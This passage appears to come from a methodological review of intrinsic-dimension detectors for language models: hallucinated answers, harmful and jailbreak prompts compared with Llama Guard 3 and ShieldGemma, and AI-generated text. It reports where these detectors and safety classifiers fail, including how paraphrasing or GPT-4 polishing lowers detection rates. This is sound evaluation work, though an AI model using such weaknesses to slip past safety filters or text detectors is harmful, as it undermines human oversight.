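They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four datasets, with no solved examples in the prompt.

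| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, refined | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local dimension, basic | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

Semantic entropy, the strongest competitor, samples ten answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Local dimension needs only one answer per question, plus the reference set. Its lead over semantic entropy nearly disappeared when the prompt included five solved examples. In the four comparisons with such prompts, the refined version of local dimension led in three, by 0.010, 0.007 and 0.001, and trailed in the other by 0.012.

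An AUROC of 0.746 is too low for reliable filtering. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers also flags about 46 per cent of the right ones.

### Dimension or distance from other answers

Yin and colleagues suggest that wrong answers have a higher dimension because they mix the human style of the prompt with the model's own style. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. The mixed answers usually had higher estimated dimensions, but the paper shows only a few examples. In one of them, the last-token estimate was slightly lower for the model's wrong answer (6.70) than for the correct one (6.72).

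A simpler possibility is that the score measures how unusual an answer is. Suppose the reference states are evenly spaced along a line from −1 to 1, and all of them count as neighbours. For a state at the centre, the formula gives a dimension of 1. A state on the same line but 10 units from the centre is between 9 and 11 units from each neighbour. The ratios of these distances are all close to 1, so the formula gives a dimension of 10.3, even though every state lies on the same line.

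Two of the paper's findings fit this explanation. Detection worked best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset, at which point the estimate is no longer local. Taking neighbours from a different dataset lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04 and sometimes raised it, even though the estimate then describes an answer's position relative to a cloud of points it does not belong to. Comparing the score with plain distance from the average answer would show whether dimension adds anything.

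Answer length could also contribute to the result. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "The title role was played by James Coburn" scores only 0.4 in the usual version of Rouge-L and counts as wrong. When they used a language model to judge the meaning instead, local dimension still beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, by 0.781 to 0.715, so the overlap score does not account for the result. But wrong answers may still be longer or end differently, and the study has no baseline that uses only the length or the last word.

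A threshold that works for one model may fail after further training. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 756 instruction tasks and found that average dimension tended to rise as the model improved, and that at some checkpoints accuracy and dimension fell together. Checkpoints with a higher average dimension therefore tended to get more answers right, even though a lower dimension points to a right answer within a single model. The two Llama-2 models answered between 26 and 72 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset. These results do not show how well the method would work on a model that makes fewer or subtler mistakes.

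### Harmful prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues used a prompt's tokens to decide whether it was harmful before the model answered. They took 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign prompts, each 500 to 1,000 tokens long, from each of three public datasets of malicious prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran the prompts through Llama-3-8B, estimated the dimension at every layer with GRIDE, and trained a linear classifier on the estimates. A second classifier used the average entropy of the tuned lens's early predictions from each layer.

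They compared both probes with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two language models trained to recognise unsafe content. The table shows accuracy on prompts held out from training, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | Entropy probe | Dimension probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| Jailbreak | 52% | 53% | 65% | 92% |
| Attack | 67% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

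The probes have an advantage in the comparison with the safety models because they were trained on 80 per cent of the dataset that supplied the test prompts. The safety models had to apply their own definitions of unsafe content. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that labels in public datasets can mix real attacks with toxic or political text.

The entropy probe is the more demanding baseline because it had the same training data as the dimension probe. It did better on two of the three datasets. The dimension probe did better on the third, which contains jailbreak prompts, but that result is doubtful. When the researchers repeated the test on shorter jailbreak prompts, in four ranges between 100 and 500 tokens, the dimension probe scored 59 to 68 per cent and the entropy probe 88 to 98 per cent. Swapping the two jailbreak results in the main table would remove the contradiction. The probes'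 ranking also reverses on the other two datasets at 500 to 600 tokens, so the results may have been mislabelled. If they were, the entropy probe was better throughout.

### What else could separate the prompts

Length is unlikely to explain most of the result on the Malicious and Attack datasets. Among prompts of similar length, grouped into 100-token ranges, the dimension probe still classified 79 to 97 per cent correctly. However, the researchers do not report how many harmful and benign prompts each range contained. If 80 per cent of the prompts in a range were harmful, a classifier that labelled every prompt harmful would be right for 80 per cent of them.

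Format and genre are more serious problems, especially in the Attack dataset. It contained only harmful prompts, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign examples from the Pile. The classifier therefore had to distinguish attempts to manipulate a chatbot from web pages, code and legal documents. Dimension varies with genre even among harmless texts, so a classifier could succeed here without detecting harm.

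Vocabulary could matter as well. In another experiment, the researchers replaced words in Wikipedia texts with random ones, and replacing 10 per cent was enough to raise the dimension measurably. A jailbreak with unusual words or invented names might stand out for this reason alone. The researchers did not test a classifier that used only word counts or repetition.

The dimension probe also worked on datasets other than the one it was trained on, particularly after training on Malicious or Attack. This is the best evidence that its success doesn't depend on a quirk of one dataset. But jailbreaks from different collections may share a style, such as long instructions or role-play. Testing the probe on harmless prompts in that style would help show whether it is detecting the style rather than the jailbreak.

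Even if the accuracy carried over to real use, most alarms would probably be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the probe classifies 94 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 94 harmful prompts but also flags 594 harmless ones, so only 14 per cent of the flagged prompts are harmful.

### Machine-written text

Dimension became a popular way to detect machine-written text after Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues found that it differs between human and generated writing (*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, 2023). They ran texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa and estimated the persistent homology dimension of each text's token vectors. Human-written English texts mostly scored between 9 and 10, while texts from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 averaged about 8. Their detector classifies a text by this dimension alone.

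With its threshold set to misclassify only 1 per cent of human texts, the dimension detector caught 25 per cent of GPT-2 texts, 28 per cent of OPT texts and 40 per cent of GPT-3.5 texts. OpenAI's detector caught 30 per cent of the GPT-3.5 texts, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 7 per cent. After a paraphrasing model rewrote the GPT-3.5 texts, the dimension detector still caught 41 per cent, but OpenAI's caught only 16 per cent.

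Tulchinskii and colleagues also compared a dimension-based detector with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to recognise machine-written text, using a test in which half the texts were human-written. The table shows averages of their accuracy figures over three types of text and, separately, over three generators.

| Test texts | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of text as in training | 99% | 81% |
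| Another type of text | 51% | 80% |
| Same generator as in training | 99% | 79% |
| Another generator | 97% | 79% |

The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on familiar types of text and no better than guessing on others. The dimension method was less accurate but stable. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the dimension method as robust but modest in quality. It instead improves trained classifiers by removing parts of the text embeddings that carry misleading information about topic and style. This raised average performance on unfamiliar data by up to 9 per cent with RoBERTa and 14 per cent with BERT.

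Dimension is more stable across some types of text than others. Tulchinskii and colleagues found average dimensions between 9.2 and 9.6 for Wikipedia articles, Reddit stories and Stack Exchange answers. But Pedashenko and colleagues found a difference of about 2 units between scientific papers and fiction. That is larger than the gap of about 1.5 units between human and machine text, so using one threshold for all genres would tend to misclassify human-written papers.

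The dimension detector shows the same weakness on student essays. At a threshold that misclassified 27 per cent of human-written Wikipedia introductions, it wrongly flagged 26 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers but under 1 per cent of those by native speakers. OpenAI's detector and GPTZero flagged even more of the non-native essays, 58 and 52 per cent. After GPT-4 polished these essays, the dimension detector flagged only 8 per cent of them, probably because the editing made their vocabulary more varied.

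### Why the gap would shrink

Pedashenko and colleagues, citing Kuznetsov and colleagues, write that the difference between human and machine text is smaller for newer models, but they give no figures. If the detector mainly responds to repetition, which lowers a text's dimension, the difference should shrink as developers make models less repetitive, for example by instruction tuning.

A small rise in the average dimension of machine texts can make such a detector useless. Suppose the dimensions of human and machine texts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and human texts average 9.5. A threshold of 7.2 then misclassifies 1 per cent of human texts. The detector catches about 20 per cent of machine texts if they average 8, but only 3 per cent if they average 9.

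The gap also seems to have become unreliable. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewrites of human texts scored about the same as the originals or higher, so the detector would often have rated them at least as human. Greater randomness can have the same effect. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that text generated at high temperature has a higher average dimension than human writing.

Repetition may not be the whole explanation. The detector still worked when Tulchinskii and colleagues asked ChatGPT for simpler or more complex words, and when the paraphrasing model reworded and reordered sentences. But both tests used models from 2023 or earlier, and a paraphrase can repeat words as often as the original.

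### What an independent test needs

For each of the three uses, researchers should choose the layer, estimator and threshold on one set of data and test them on models and topics not used to choose them. Splitting a dataset at random is not enough, because variants of one jailbreak template or several texts on one subject can end up in both the selection and test sets.

The two classes should also match in length and genre. Harmful prompts need harmless counterparts with similar instructions and role-play. Human and machine texts should cover the same subjects in the same format, and include both simple and advanced writing. One could compare right and wrong answers that have the same number of tokens and the same kind of ending.

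Every test needs a baseline classifier that uses only simple properties of the text, such as its length, variety of words, rate of repetition and compressed size. Researchers could train it on the same examples, then add dimension or entropy and measure the improvement on new data. They should report this improvement at a low false alarm rate as well as on average. If the added measure brings no improvement, the detector may still work, but the simple properties would work as well without requiring access to hidden states.
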